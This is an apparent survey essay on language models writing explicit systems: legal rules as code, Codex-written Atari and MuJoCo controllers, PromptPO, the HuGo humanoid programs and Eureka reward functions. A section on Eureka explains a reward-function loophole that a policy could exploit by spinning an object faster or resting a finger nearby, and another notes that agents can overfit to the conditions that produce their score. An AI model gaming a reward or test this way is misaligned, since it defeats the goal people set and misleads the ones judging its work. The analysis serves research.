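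Chaudhri and colleagues want something larger, a public collection of knowledge modules that engineers could install as easily as a software library. Robotics teams now build the everyday knowledge their robots need from scratch for each project. Each piece of knowledge in the collection would be recorded with its source and the situations where it applies, since most knowledge is not true everywhere. In biology, for example, a drug may increase a gene's activity in one context and reduce it in another. Knowledge written in one formal language also tends to be hard to use in another. Coding agents might be good at translating it, as they were with Bun, but few knowledge bases have a test suite like Bun's to catch mistakes.

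### Turning laws into code

Law looks like a good place for cheap AI labor to succeed, because its rules are already written down. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) used GPT-4o to convert the data-breach notification laws of 13 US states into Python code that records each provision, its details and its cross-references. Nearly all the code ran. Precision (the share of extracted items that were correct) and recall (the share of the items in the law that the model found) were high for most kinds of detail, and the method also worked on previously unseen laws. The code is useful for comparing laws or tracing a requirement to its source, but deciding whether a company has broken the law is a further step.

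Code can run without errors and still encode the wrong rule. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes using a January 2024 language model to translate short rules into code. In a warm-up, the model called a function that did not exist, an error that is easy to catch because the program stops. Of the four main attempts, only one did what the rule required, though it mixed a definition into the rule. The other three produced code that ran and looked correct but was wrong.

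One of the three contained a check that returned true when there was nothing to check. Another concerned a satellite and the International Space Station, but its code measured distance along the Earth's surface, so a point 400 kilometers up was at zero distance from the ground directly below. A lawyer reading the code would probably miss this, and a programmer might too, but a test with two objects at different heights would have caught it. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends that models propose code and people verify it against such tests. It also expects newer models to translate better, so the failure rate of a 2024 model is weak evidence about current ones.

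Another paper on language models and legal rules, *Confidently Wrong* (2026), calls rule writing the bottleneck. In its system, one model drafts rules from the official text, receives criticism and revises until the quality stops improving. Ordinary code then applies the finished rules the same way every time, which removes errors in applying them. The paper does not claim to have solved the problem of capturing what the legislators meant. It also does not disclose the details of its quality checks, so outsiders would find them difficult to assess.

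None of these tests covers a tax code or a clinical guideline, and none measures how often a system in daily use gets real cases wrong. A tax office or hospital would need to know that error rate before relying on machine-written rules.

### Where experts are still needed

Some expertise is never written down. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, is very optimistic about automating science, but still ranks human scientists above AI in tacit experimental understanding, the feel for laboratory work that people gain by doing it. A language model that learned from text has the same difficulty capturing this knowledge as a knowledge engineer taking notes. The model may be worse off, since the engineer could at least watch the expert work.

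Data can sometimes fill the gap. Meta-DENDRAL, a 1970s successor of DENDRAL, learned rules for interpreting chemical measurements from examples. Cheap engineering should make projects like this more common, because agents can clean the records and try many forms of rule. The knowledge in such a system is learned, even though the finished system is explicit. If experts know something that neither texts nor records contain, somebody still has to ask them. An AI interviewer with unlimited time might do this better than a busy engineer, though the experts' time would still be scarce.

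When experts disagree, choosing which view to put in the program matters more than the labor of collecting their opinions. An AI agent could gather everything specialists have published on penicillin for meningitis and show exactly where they disagree, which would have saved MYCIN's builders a lot of work. A hospital would still have to choose a policy and take responsibility for it.

Expert sign-off could become less reliable as models improve. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models pass on reliable information without understanding the reasons that justify it, and that people who rely on them lose the incentive to understand it themselves. An expert who has approved 500 correct rules may not read the next one carefully. The explanations that Garrido-Merchán and Puente store beside each fact would help a reviewer, and supply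 some of the reasons that MYCIN's rules lacked. But the same model writes both the fact and the explanation, so a wrong fact can come with a convincing explanation.

### Whether to query the model directly

The strongest counterargument is that language models already hold much of what experts once had to dictate. Senator describes them as another way of capturing knowledge, in this case from text on the internet. That knowledge is extensive and easy to access, but nobody has curated it and some of it is wrong. If a model can already explain bacterial infections, interviews like the ones Cohen, Axline and Shortliffe spent their time on are largely unnecessary for textbook knowledge.

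But if the model already has the knowledge, it is not obvious why anyone should write it out as rules. A user could ask the model, which can also handle questions in ordinary language and consider details that no rule mentions. This objection seems clearly right for Plato, whose few hundred Prolog facts are a small and clumsy extract of what the model could have given the user directly. The extract also inherits the model's errors, so unless someone checks it, it is no more reliable than the model.

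A checked extract has some advantages. Garrido-Merchán and Puente give the example of a model that kept answering that Pope Francis was alive because its training data ended before he died. In a knowledge base, an expert can correct this in one line, and every later answer that depends on it will change too. The same question always gets the same answer, and a user can see which facts and rules produced it. Chaudhri and colleagues think curated knowledge works better than learning from data when the rules are readily available or the task demands high accuracy and transparency, as in calculating income tax.

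These advantages depend heavily on checking by experts, which cheap AI labor does not supply. Writing the rules out therefore makes most sense where an institution would pay for that checking anyway. A tax authority, for example, has to apply one set of published rules to millions of people and defend each result. It could still use a model to read documents and ask taxpayers questions, and leave the calculation to code.

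## Coding agents that write and revise a controller

A program that plays a game or steers a simulated robot gets a score every time it runs, so a coding agent can test its own rules many times without the expert review that tax rules and drug doses need. This makes V very small in the cost comparison, as long as the score measures what people want. If cheap engineering labor can produce good explicit systems anywhere, it should do so for tasks like these.

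Weng got the idea while maintaining EnvPool, a library of game environments. He wanted a lightweight automatic test that the games were behaving correctly, but running a neural network for every test took too much compute. So he asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4, to write ordinary code that plays the games.

### The heuristic learning loop

Weng's first request was simply for a strategy that solves Breakout, and the result was mediocre. A low score told him little, because the fault could lie in how the program read the screen, what it assumed each action did, how he ran the test, or the strategy itself. He then asked the agent to maintain a whole cycle of work:

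1. Try the actions and record what changes.
2. Write state detectors, which turn raw observations into useful facts such as the ball's position.
3. Write a policy that uses those facts.
4. Play full games and log the score of each version.
5. Make videos or graphs and find the moment where play went wrong.
6. Edit the code to fix that failure.
7. Simplify the code, rerun the old tests, and go back to step 4.

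Reinforcement learning also runs a policy, collects feedback and updates the policy. In its simplest form, the update to a neural network is:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + α∇J(θₖ)

Here θₖ is the list of weights after k updates, J is the expected score, ∇J is the direction in which small changes to the weights raise the score fastest, and α is a small number that sets the size of the change. Garnier and colleagues write the coding agent's update as:

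cₖ₊₁ = A(cₖ, τₖ, J(cₖ), Lₖ)

The agent A takes the current program cₖ, a recording τₖ of what happened when it ran, its score J(cₖ), and a log Lₖ of everything tried so far, including the failures. It returns a new program. The agent's weights stay fixed.

A coding agent can replace a controller's whole strategy in one edit, while a weight update changes it only slightly. The agent can learn from a video or an error message as well as a score. But an edit can also make the program much worse. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite Atari controllers after each game. Every revision ran without crashing, but 72% of the 360 games scored below the best earlier game in the same run. The method works only if the best version is saved, which is why Weng's loop includes logs and old tests. An agent can also keep track of only so many interacting rules,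 a limit Weng calls coupling complexity.

### Breakout, from 387 to 864

Breakout has a maximum score of 864, which a player reaches by clearing two 432-point walls of bricks. Codex first found the ball, paddle and bricks by their colors. It then searched the game's 128 bytes of memory for the bytes that tracked their positions, so the policy could read them directly. The first policy moved the paddle to where the ball would land and scored 99. A later version scored 387 after about 43,000 steps of play in total.

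At 387 the program rarely missed the ball, but the ball had settled into a repeating path that hit no new bricks. A person tuning the program might have kept working on the accuracy of its returns. Codex looked at the video and the last few dozen steps of the log, and concluded that the ball's path needed some disturbance. It added a rule that works roughly like this:

```
if steps_without_points < 1024:
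    aim = landing_point
else:
    aim = landing_point + offset   # +12, -12, +6, then -6 pixels
```

The ball now strikes a different part of the paddle and leaves at a different angle. This raised the score to 507.

The program next failed on fast balls that were already low. It aimed at where such a ball would be six steps later, which sent the paddle too far. Codex added a separate case that looks only three steps ahead, and the score jumped to 839.

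Many of the changes Codex tried to gain the last 25 points had no effect. The useful one applies only after the first wall is cleared. With few bricks left, the offset that broke the loops could pull the paddle away from the ball at the last moment, so the new code shrinks the offset to zero over the final eight steps before contact. Codex also added a two-pixel correction for the delay between a command and the paddle's movement. The finished program scored 864 in all three of its test games.

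Codex then replaced the memory reader with code that finds the objects in the image. That version reached 864 within seven games, or 14,504 steps. Weng warns that this doesn't mean Codex learned Breakout from images in 14,504 steps, because it had already worked out the strategy using the memory reader.

### Ant and HalfCheetah

Ant is a four-legged robot with eight motorized joints in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers often use to test reinforcement learning. The score mainly rewards moving forward. Weng told Codex to keep raising the score, to keep its results reproducible and not to train a neural network, but he did not suggest a method.

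Codex chose a rhythmic gait. Each joint follows a target angle that rises and falls like a wave, with the left and right legs half a cycle apart. The further a joint is from its target, the harder the controller pushes it back. This first version averaged 2,291 over five random starting conditions. Steering corrections and better settings raised the average to 3,025, and a more complicated wave shape raised it to 3,162 after 50,000 steps. A broad search over the settings did not reliably improve on this, so Codex changed its approach.

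It kept the gait and added model predictive control, which means simulating a short stretch of the future before each action. The controller repeats these steps throughout the walk:

1. Compute the gait's action for this moment.
2. Generate several dozen short sequences of small random corrections to it.
3. Try each sequence in a local copy of the simulator and score the result.
4. Apply only the first correction from the best sequence.
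5. Observe the robot's new position and plan again, starting from what remains of the last plan.

The score rose to 3,636 with the first planner and to 6,146 after more tuning, at a total of 106,300 steps. When Weng reran the final version for five episodes, it averaged 6,005.5. The best episode scored 6,146 and the other four averaged about 5,970, so the result did not depend on one lucky start. Weng says scores above 6,000 are in the range of common results from deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks.

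The total of 106,300 steps leaves out almost all of the simulation behind the score, because the log includes only the steps the robot took. One configuration tried 48 sequences of eight steps each, or 384 simulated steps, for every step the robot took.

On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a plane, a controller that combined gait rules with planning scored an average of 11,836.7 over five episodes, with little variation between them. Weng again puts this in the range of common deep reinforcement learning results.

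### VizDoom and 57 Atari games

VizDoom is a test environment built on the first-person shooter *Doom*. Codex wrote a program that finds enemies and supplies by color and shape. It attacks visible monsters, looks for supplies when health or ammunition runs low, and otherwise explores. Some early versions used the game's map or contained branches for particular starting conditions, but the final version did neither. In the D3 Battle scenario, it averaged 557 points over ten games, with a minimum of 440. Weng gives no score for a learned policy on this scenario, so the result shows that such a program can play, but not how well it plays compared with a learned policy.

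The Atari experiment is a better test because Weng did not pick only the games that worked. Codex attempted all 57 games in a standard set, three times with access to the game's memory and three times with the screen image, for 342 runs in total. Each agent received the same instructions and no human help. The rules banned neural networks and reading the game's source code, and every step of play counted toward the budget.

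Weng compares the runs with two implementations of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. He uses human-normalized scores:

(program's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

A result of 0 is therefore random play and 1 is human level. The medians across games were:

| Steps of play | Codex, screen image | Codex, game memory | PPO |
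|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | 0.32 | 0.26 | clearly lower |
| About 10 million | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.88 and 0.92 |

The agents learned much faster at first, but PPO had overtaken them by 10 million steps. Codex's median score is 0.83 when the better of the two input types is used for each game, against 0.80 and 0.98 for the PPO implementations. Using the best of six runs for each game raises Codex's median to 1.18, but picking runs after seeing their scores favors the agent. Results also differed greatly between games. PPO was much stronger on Atlantis, Video Pinball and Road Runner, while the agents' programs did relatively well on Asterix, Bowling and Tennis. On Montezuma's Revenge, the best run essentially followed a fixed list of moves.

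Weng's programs and the PPO agents may also have played under slightly different settings. His programs could act on every frame, whereas PPO agents usually act on every fourth, so one step may not cover the same amount of play for both. His settings also turned off sticky actions, which randomly repeat the previous move so that a program cannot rely on exact timing.

Weng says the comparison covers only interaction with the game. It leaves out the computing used by an agent that reads logs, watches videos and writes code. This is a large omission for Atari, because the games take very little computing to run and saving steps saves little money. Saving steps matters far more when each one is an expensive simulation or an experiment on a real machine.

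Ahmed and colleagues found something similar on six Atari games with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and at most 20 rewrites per run. Their programs beat PPO trained for 20 million steps on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, and lost to it on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. Separate software gave each program a list of the objects on the screen and their speeds, so the language model did not have to write code to extract them from the image.

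### Flow control

Weng's essay is one person's report on his own experiments, and Codex wrote the experiment notes. Garnier and colleagues tested the method more strictly on controlling fluid flows. One task is to reduce the drag on a cylinder in a stream by pushing fluid through small jets on its surface. The controller receives only some sensor readings, and simulating the flow takes a lot of computation.

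The study used 13 tasks from two published benchmark collections. Each coding agent got the same number of simulation steps as the reinforcement learning algorithms it competed with, and abandoned trials counted in full toward this limit. The agents could use only the public sensors and controls. They could not change the reward, read hidden variables, load a neural network, or copy the simulator to look ahead. The ban on copying the simulator would have disqualified Weng's Ant controller. The agents then removed unnecessary parts from the best programs and tested what remained on new random seeds or longer runs.

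Compared with the best of three reinforcement learning algorithms on each task, the written controllers did better on eight tasks, equally well on two and worse on three. In a simulated turbulent channel, the written controller cut drag by nearly 40%, against about 30% for the best learned one. Its main rule is short:

s = −0.264v + 0.211u

Here u is the flow speed along the wall and v is the speed toward or away from it, both measured relative to the average over that wall. The controller smooths s between neighboring points, subtracts the average and limits the result to a fixed range. When the researchers removed the step that puts u and v on a common scale, the score fell sharply, to between 0.02 and 0.05.

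Some of the 13 tasks ended in a controller that does not respond to the flow. The program for mixing a fluid switches between two actions every 42 steps and ignores the sensors, and another follows a fixed schedule of 18 numbers. One of the cylinder controllers multiplies its readings by a learned list of weights, but it is still a short formula a person can read.

Garnier and colleagues also moved controllers to harder versions of their tasks:

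- A cylinder controller met a faster flow, with the Reynolds number (which compares the fluid's momentum with its stickiness) raised from 100 to 250. Unchanged, it scored −0.618. A limited amount of further search brought it to 0.243.
- A controller for a fluid heated from below met five times stronger heating. It scored 0.497 unchanged and 0.694 after revision.
- A controller for a falling liquid film went from five jets to ten. The agent kept its structure and changed a few numbers, such as the delay between sensing a wave and acting on it, from 11 steps to 8. After about 500 episodes it beat the best learned policy.

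The cylinder result shows that a readable rule can fail badly when conditions change. The agent could repair the rule without starting again, but it needed more simulation to do so. On an easier cylinder task, the researchers also ran the controllers for 400 steps instead of the usual 80. The PPO policy became unstable soon after the 80 steps it had trained on. The written controller stayed stable, but so did a policy trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), another reinforcement learning algorithm, so not all the learned policies had this weakness.

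Extra information did not help the agent either. When it received measurements from the whole flow around the cylinder instead of the usual sensors, its best controller scored −0.333, compared with −0.124 for the original and about zero for SAC. The researchers suggest that more inputs give the agent a larger space of programs to search.

Codex, running GPT-5.5, cost a modest $11.90 per task on average at public prices, excluding simulation, for which both sides had the same budget. The choice of model mattered more than this cost. On the seven smaller tasks, Codex's average score was more than twice that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI supported the experiments, so an independent replication of that ranking would be useful.

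### PromptPO

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, tried a simpler loop called PromptPO. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a Python description of what the controller can observe, what it can do and how the reward works, but not the transition dynamics, the rules that determine what happens after each action.

The model first writes a function that summarizes how a run went. It then writes ten candidate policies, and the system runs them all. The model receives the results of the best one, writes a few sentences on how it compares with earlier attempts, and uses these to write the next round of policies.

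PromptPO matched or beat the best reinforcement learning algorithm on 15 of 19 tasks, and on 11 it needed less than a tenth as many steps. The tasks were five randomly generated grid worlds, a maze, four robot-arm tasks, six MuJoCo tasks, and simulations of insulin dosing, pandemic lockdowns and highway merging. PromptPO outperformed PPO on insulin dosing and merging within the training budget, and matched it on lockdowns with about one-sixtieth of the steps.

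The figure of 15 slightly overstates the method's success because it includes two grid worlds that neither side solved. In both, the player had to visit two special squares in the right order before the goal gave a reward. When the researchers told PromptPO about the two squares in one of these worlds, it wrote a near-optimal policy. A person can write such a hint in a sentence, but it is much harder to convey to a reinforcement learning algorithm.

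All four losses were in MuJoCo, on Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Inverted Pendulum. PromptPO learned Reacher, a simple two-jointed arm, with far fewer steps than reinforcement learning. On Swimmer it reached a similar score but needed many more steps.

### Why Ant worked in one study and failed in another

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill think language models struggle with fine-grained control. MuJoCo controllers have to set the turning force on every joint, while controllers for the robot-arm tasks, where PromptPO did well, set the direction the hand should move. This is probably part of the explanation, but Weng's controller also set the force on every joint and scored about 6,000 on Ant.

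The biggest difference is that Weng's controller could test its next moves in a copy of the simulator, while PromptPO had no access to the dynamics. Results from Ahmed and colleagues help separate the effect of planning in a simulator from that of a hand-written gait. In their MuJoCo experiments, a language model defined the controller's inputs, including rhythmic signals, and a random search set the parameters that turned them into forces. The controller did no planning. They also cite an earlier result for a planner that could use the true simulator but had no hand-written gait.

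| Controller | Rhythm written in | Plans in the simulator | Ant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Code to Control* | available | no | 1,004 |
| Earlier planner | no | yes | 1,305 |
| *Learning Beyond Gradients*, gait only | yes | no | 3,162 |
| *Learning Beyond Gradients*, final version | yes | yes | 6,006 |

The studies may have used different versions of Ant and different planning budgets, so small gaps in the table mean little. Ant also gives a bonus, usually one point, for every step the robot stays healthy, so a robot can score close to 1,004 by standing still for 1,000 steps.

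The planner did poorly without a gait, so access to the simulator was not enough by itself. Weng's gait alone got about halfway to the final score, and adding planning made up the rest. The planner probably did so well with the gait because it only had to make small corrections to a walk that already worked.

PromptPO also stuck to one kind of program. On every robotics task, it wrote a proportional controller, which pushes harder the further the robot is from a target, and then adjusted its settings. Codex switched to a new kind of controller when tuning stopped helping, but coding agents do not always do this. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) found that Codex, working alone on game characters, tested few policies and often committed to a narrow strategy. The best results came from having the agent propose the outline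 of a program and using an exhaustive search to fill in the details.

The models differed too. PromptPO used Gemini 3 Pro, the weakest of the four agents in the flow-control study. A stronger model with more freedom to experiment might do better on MuJoCo without a simulator, but neither study tested this.

No exact simulator exists for a physical robot, so somebody would have to build or learn a model accurate enough to plan with. Weng's Ant result is therefore good evidence for tasks that already have an accurate simulator, but much weaker evidence that an agent could write a walking controller for a new robot.

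### Prior exposure to the benchmarks

Comparing a coding agent with reinforcement learning only by steps of play leaves out what the agent's language model learned in training. The training data included text about Breakout and MuJoCo, and probably much of the code that people have written for them. Reinforcement learning starts from random weights, with no information about the task.

The knowledge can be very specific. On a standard maze task, PromptPO reproduced the layout given in the maze's public documentation, even though it had no internet access, so Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill replaced the maze with a new one. For the same reason, they built the random grid worlds and did not tell the model what the different kinds of square did. PromptPO still matched the best learned policies on the three grid worlds that either approach could solve, and it found its best policies in the first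 round.

This rules out a memorized map, but the model already had general methods for solving grid problems. Its policies used earlier moves to estimate what each square did, then ran value iteration, a textbook method that works backward from the goal to find the best move from every square. In the turbulent channel, the agent's rule pushes against the flow near the wall, which resembles opposition control, a method engineers have studied since the 1990s. The agent may have rediscovered this method or reproduced it from its training data.

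This kind of knowledge is an advantage for a company deciding what to build, and it doesn't matter whether a good controller came from memory. But relying on it limits how far the results extend. A factory with an unusual machine and no published literature would get less help than these benchmarks suggest. Results from student programming contests are encouraging, because their games are probably much less well documented than Atari. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the best agent outranked every human-written program in six of 12 such games.

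An agent can also tune its program to the exact conditions that produce its score, a problem that hidden tests solve. *ControlHarbor* (2026), a benchmark for controllers designed by coding agents, grades them on random seeds the agent never sees and under physical disturbances. It criticizes earlier studies of heuristic learning because each used its own scoring and tested robustness late or not at all. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) likewise withholds its evaluation results from the agent. Such tests would show whether a controller works beyond the runs the agent observed, but a model trained on the solution to a well-known task would still pass them.

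## Language models that write robot programs and reward functions

Hand-written programs still run most factory robots. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, the large majority of deployed industrial robots follow scripted routines or take commands from a remote operator. A script works well when every part arrives in the same place, but a robot in a kitchen or hospital would need a new program for almost every task.

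Language models can take over this work in two ways. They can write the policy itself, as in heuristic learning and PromptPO, and the finished code then controls the robot. Or they can write only the reward function, the code that scores behavior during training, and reinforcement learning then trains a neural network to control the robot.

### Code as Policies and Voyager

Code as Policies, which Jacky Liang and colleagues published in 2023, was the first demonstration that a language model could write working robot programs, as Choi, Ye and colleagues recount in *HuGo* (2026). The model received an instruction and a set of ready-made functions, and it wrote code that combined them. For "put the red block on the blue block", such a program might look like this:

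```
red = find("red block")
blue = find("blue block")
pick(red)
place(red, on_top_of=blue)
```

The program is short because the functions handle the difficult parts, finding and gripping objects. Voyager, also from 2023, wrote its own functions while playing Minecraft and saved them in a growing library, as Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe in *HexaShell*.

Early systems like Code as Policies used functions that people had written and tuned, and one of these functions, `stack_objs_in_order()`, did nearly a whole task. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such functions helped. They asked 12 language models to write programs for seven simulated tasks, such as lifting a cube, wiping up a spill and handing an object from one arm to the other. Success fell steadily as they replaced the convenient functions with the basic ones that robotics programmers use. Seven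 of the researchers wrote programs with the basic functions and had a success rate of 88.5%, which no model matched in a single attempt.

The models did much better when they could see what had happened and try again. Fu and colleagues built an agent that received a written description of each change in the scene and had nine helper functions taken from earlier successful programs, much like Voyager's library. It matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. The comparison somewhat favors the agent, because it could write new code after a failure and the human programs could not.

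### HuGo on a humanoid robot

In HuGo, from September 2026, GPT-5.4 writes programs to control a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and is given no ready-made skills. It receives a description of the task, some of the robot's measurements, and a list of what the program can observe and command. The program it writes outputs ten numbers at every step: three for walking and turning, three for the position of each hand, and one for body height. A previously trained neural network converts these numbers into joint movements.

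In simplified form, a program for pressing a button could work like this:

```
if phase == "approach":
    walk to a spot in front of the button
    if close to that spot: phase = "press"
if phase == "press":
    stand still
    move the nearer hand to the button
```

The program is a closed-loop policy that runs 10 or 50 times a second and corrects its commands as the robot moves. The language model is too slow to query at that rate. The program gets object positions as numbers from the simulator or motion-capture cameras in the laboratory, so it never has to recognize a button in an image.

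Choi and colleagues run each program from 100 starting positions and show the model a failed run. The model writes a small analysis program that summarizes the numbers and picks out useful video frames. The model then diagnoses the failure and edits the code. The search keeps an edit only if it raises the success rate, and stops after three failed edits in a row. The researchers repeat this process ten times and keep the best program.

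The researchers compared the results with those of a neural policy that gave the same ten commands and had trained for 384 million steps on rewards they designed by hand. The table shows success rates from 100 new starting positions. SONIC is a different low-level network, trained on a large collection of human movements.

| Task | Neural policy | HuGo before edits | HuGo | HuGo on SONIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
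| Duck under two low gates | 11% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| Turn sideways through narrow gates | 0% | 67% | 96% | 98% |
| Press a button | 7% | 74% | 80% | 86% |
| Push a box to a target | 2% | 49% | 89% | 62% |
| Lift a box | 0% | 45% | 76% | 25% |

The neural policy scored so low that its reward or training settings were probably poor. For example, it often pushed the box to the target and then past it. HDMI, which learns from human demonstrations, is a stronger baseline. HuGo matched it at opening a door (both about 100%) but reached 81% at carrying a bread box, compared with 98% for HDMI.

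HuGo needs no demonstration or reward function for a new task. Ten attempts cost about $11 in model usage and take a few hours, while one training run of the neural policy took more than two days. A single attempt is unreliable, succeeding 44% of the time on average, compared with 79% for the best of ten. The $11 excludes the cost of training the low-level network, which every later task can reuse.

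The choice of low-level network strongly affects the results. With SONIC, success at lifting the box fell from 76% to 25%, because SONIC missed its hand targets by about 4 centimeters and the arms knocked the box off its stand. The language model detected the fall but never identified the arms' approach as the cause. After the researchers added a short hint about the geometry, success rose to 72%. Both networks also had trouble keeping enough pressure on the box to hold it.

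On the physical robot, the best button program succeeded in 93% of 15 trials and the best box program, which had the geometry hint, in 67%. Another button program's success rate fell from 90% in simulation to 20% on the robot, because the hand stopped a few centimeters short. When Choi and colleagues ran the same editing process on the real robot, the model changed the program so that the hand reached further and held the press longer, and success rose to 90% over ten trials.

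### Writing the walking code too

*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a large robotics test, includes a soccer task that gives some evidence of what happens when a coding agent has no low-level network to rely on. The agent controls every joint of two humanoid robots in a match against a simulated opponent. In one version it has only CPUs, and in the other it also has a GPU, a reinforcement learning library and an example of how to train.

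Without the chip, the agents wrote walking code by hand and won none of 20 matches under the settings that imitate a real robot. With it, they trained a neural policy in 17 of 20 attempts and won four, all with trained policies. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest agent in the test, won 10–8 with a trained policy and lost 3–13 with a hand-written gait. Wang and colleagues caution that the two versions differ in several ways, so a single task can't show which difference mattered. Weng's four-legged Ant walked using written rules, but a humanoid is much harder to balance.

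### Eureka

An agent that trains a policy needs a reward function, and these are hard to write. A survey cited by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, found that 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners design them by trial and error, and 89% said that their results were not the best possible. Eureka automates the trial and error:

1. GPT-4 reads the parts of the simulator's code that define what the robot can observe and do, along with a sentence describing the task.
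2. It writes 16 different reward functions.
3. For each one, reinforcement learning trains a neural policy in simulation.
4. A separate task score, such as whether the hand turned the cup, ranks the trained policies.
5. GPT-4 receives the best reward function and a record of how each part of it, and the task score, changed during training.
6. It writes 16 new versions, and the loop returns to step 3.

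Eureka runs five rounds per search and repeats the search five times, so it can try 400 reward functions for one task. The training record in step 5 helps GPT-4 identify which part of the reward isn't working. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the task score, the average normalized result on nine of the tasks dropped by 28.6%.

Ma and colleagues compared these rewards with ones written by the researchers who had designed the benchmark tasks. They report that Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on 24 of the 29 tasks (all nine in one collection and 15 of 20 in the other). The training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which favored the experts. Eureka had an advantage too, because it could test hundreds of candidates against the same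 task score used in the comparison.

This is good evidence that cheap engineering labor helps learned systems. The language model did the tedious work, the simulation used a great deal of computation, and the result was a better neural network. Eureka also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen, which Ma and colleagues say nobody had done before.

### A reward function with a loophole

One reward function that Ma and colleagues print is for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation. After several edits by GPT-4, it amounts to:

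```
if spin > 0.5:
    penalty = exp(-5 * (spin - 0.5))
else:
    penalty = 0

reward = 0.5 * exp(-30 * rotation_error)
       + 0.3 * exp(-10 * fingertip_distance)
       - 0.2 * penalty
```

The function exp(−x) equals 1 when x is 0 and shrinks toward 0 as x grows. The first part of the reward is therefore highest when the object points the right way, and the second is highest when a fingertip is close to the object. The penalty is meant to keep the object from spinning too fast.

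But the penalty wrongly shrinks as the object spins faster past the limit of 0.5. It is close to 1 just above the limit, about 0.08 at a speed of 1, and about 0.0006 at a speed of 2, so a policy can avoid nearly all of it by spinning the object much faster. The hand can also earn up to 0.3 in reward at every step by resting a finger near the object without turning it. The printed code doesn't show whether any trained hand used either loophole.

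A person can find the flaw by reading a few lines of code but could easily miss it in the training record, where a penalty falling toward zero looks the same whether the object is spinning slowly or very fast.

Eureka has some protection against reward loopholes because it picks rewards by the separate task score, which would fall if a loophole ruined the task. This doesn't help when the score leaves something out. Ma and colleagues tried giving Eureka a person's written comments instead of the score when training a humanoid to run. The new policy ran a little slower, but its gait was safer and more stable, and a large majority of 20 people who compared videos preferred it.

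### From simulated training to real robots

All 29 of Eureka's benchmark tasks were simulated. A policy that works in simulation may fail on a real robot, because no simulator exactly reproduces friction, contact or camera images. *SimEX* (2026) describes two common remedies. Researchers can vary the simulator's settings during training, so that the policy can't depend on exact values, and automate the design of both the reward and these variations.

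Other successors use machine-written code to train neural policies. In *AnyTask* (2025), language models create the tasks and write the programs that collect training data. A neural policy trained only on this synthetic data then worked on real robots across a range of tasks. The programs are explicit systems, but they are used only for training. Choi and colleagues suggest that HuGo's programs could be used to train a camera-based policy in a similar way.

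Another approach removes the reward code. *Large Reward Models* (2026) uses models that process both images and text to generate the reward while the robot is learning. This could help with tasks where success is easy to see but hard to put into a formula. But without code, nobody can check the reward by reading it, as they could in the spinning example.

### Comparisons with end-to-end robot models

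An end-to-end robot model, such as π0.5, is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements directly. Developers usually train it on recorded demonstrations.

Fu and colleagues compared their coding agent with π0.5 and two older models on 30 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes familiar tasks so that a memorized movement no longer works. When they swapped the positions of objects, π0.5 succeeded 25% of the time on average and the agent 20%. When they changed the instruction instead, for example from moving the moka pot to moving the frying pan, π0.5 succeeded less than 1% of the time and the agent 16%. The two older models scored zero throughout.

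One explanation is that end-to-end models often ignore much of the instruction. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports that hiding the instruction during training lowered success by at most six percentage points, because the task was usually clear from the scene. A written program has to name the object to look for, so it changes when the instruction changes.

Newer agents do much better. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a set of 14 general functions for moving, looking and measuring. The agent writes a short piece of Python, sees the result, and writes the next piece. They tested it on the 50 simulated kitchen tasks that count toward the RoboCasa365 benchmark's public leaderboard. They ran the tests with and without a page of advice for each task, drafted from earlier runs. The table compares the agent with the leaderboard's top entry, the learned model Awomo-0.5I.

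| Kitchen tasks | Learned model | Agent, no advice | Agent with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions | 86.5% | 65.6% | 91.1% |
| Longer tasks, seen in training | 58.8% | 50.6% | 85.0% |
| Longer tasks, not seen in training | 45.2% | 61.0% | 80.0% |
| Overall | 64.4% | 59.3% | 85.6% |

Without advice, the agent beat the learned model on new combinations but trailed it on single actions and familiar combinations. With advice, the agent led on all three. Gao and colleagues ran their own evaluation with fewer episodes than the official one, so the exact margins are uncertain. On physical two-armed robots, their agent succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts at nine tasks, but these trials included no end-to-end model for comparison.

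The advice is simple, such as keeping the hand level when plugging in a charger and not letting go until the plug is fully seated. Success on that task rose from 9 to 28 out of 30. An earlier version of the system had tried to store such knowledge as code, and a coding agent wrote about 78,000 lines of task-specific tools. When the researchers reran these tools on the episodes the agent had used to build them, the tools passed only 36%. In this case, cheap labor produced a lot of specialized code that worked worse than a few general functions and a page of text.

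Wang and colleagues' wider test suggests that simulator results still overstate how well coding agents would control real robots. On 391 hard tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 77% when it had full access to the simulator and could restart as often as it liked, which a real robot can't do after dropping a glass. With only the robot's sensors and, in most tasks, no restarts, it solved 30%. In a separate set of runs, giving it the exact position of every object raised success from 28% to 45%, and unlimited restarts raised it to 53%.

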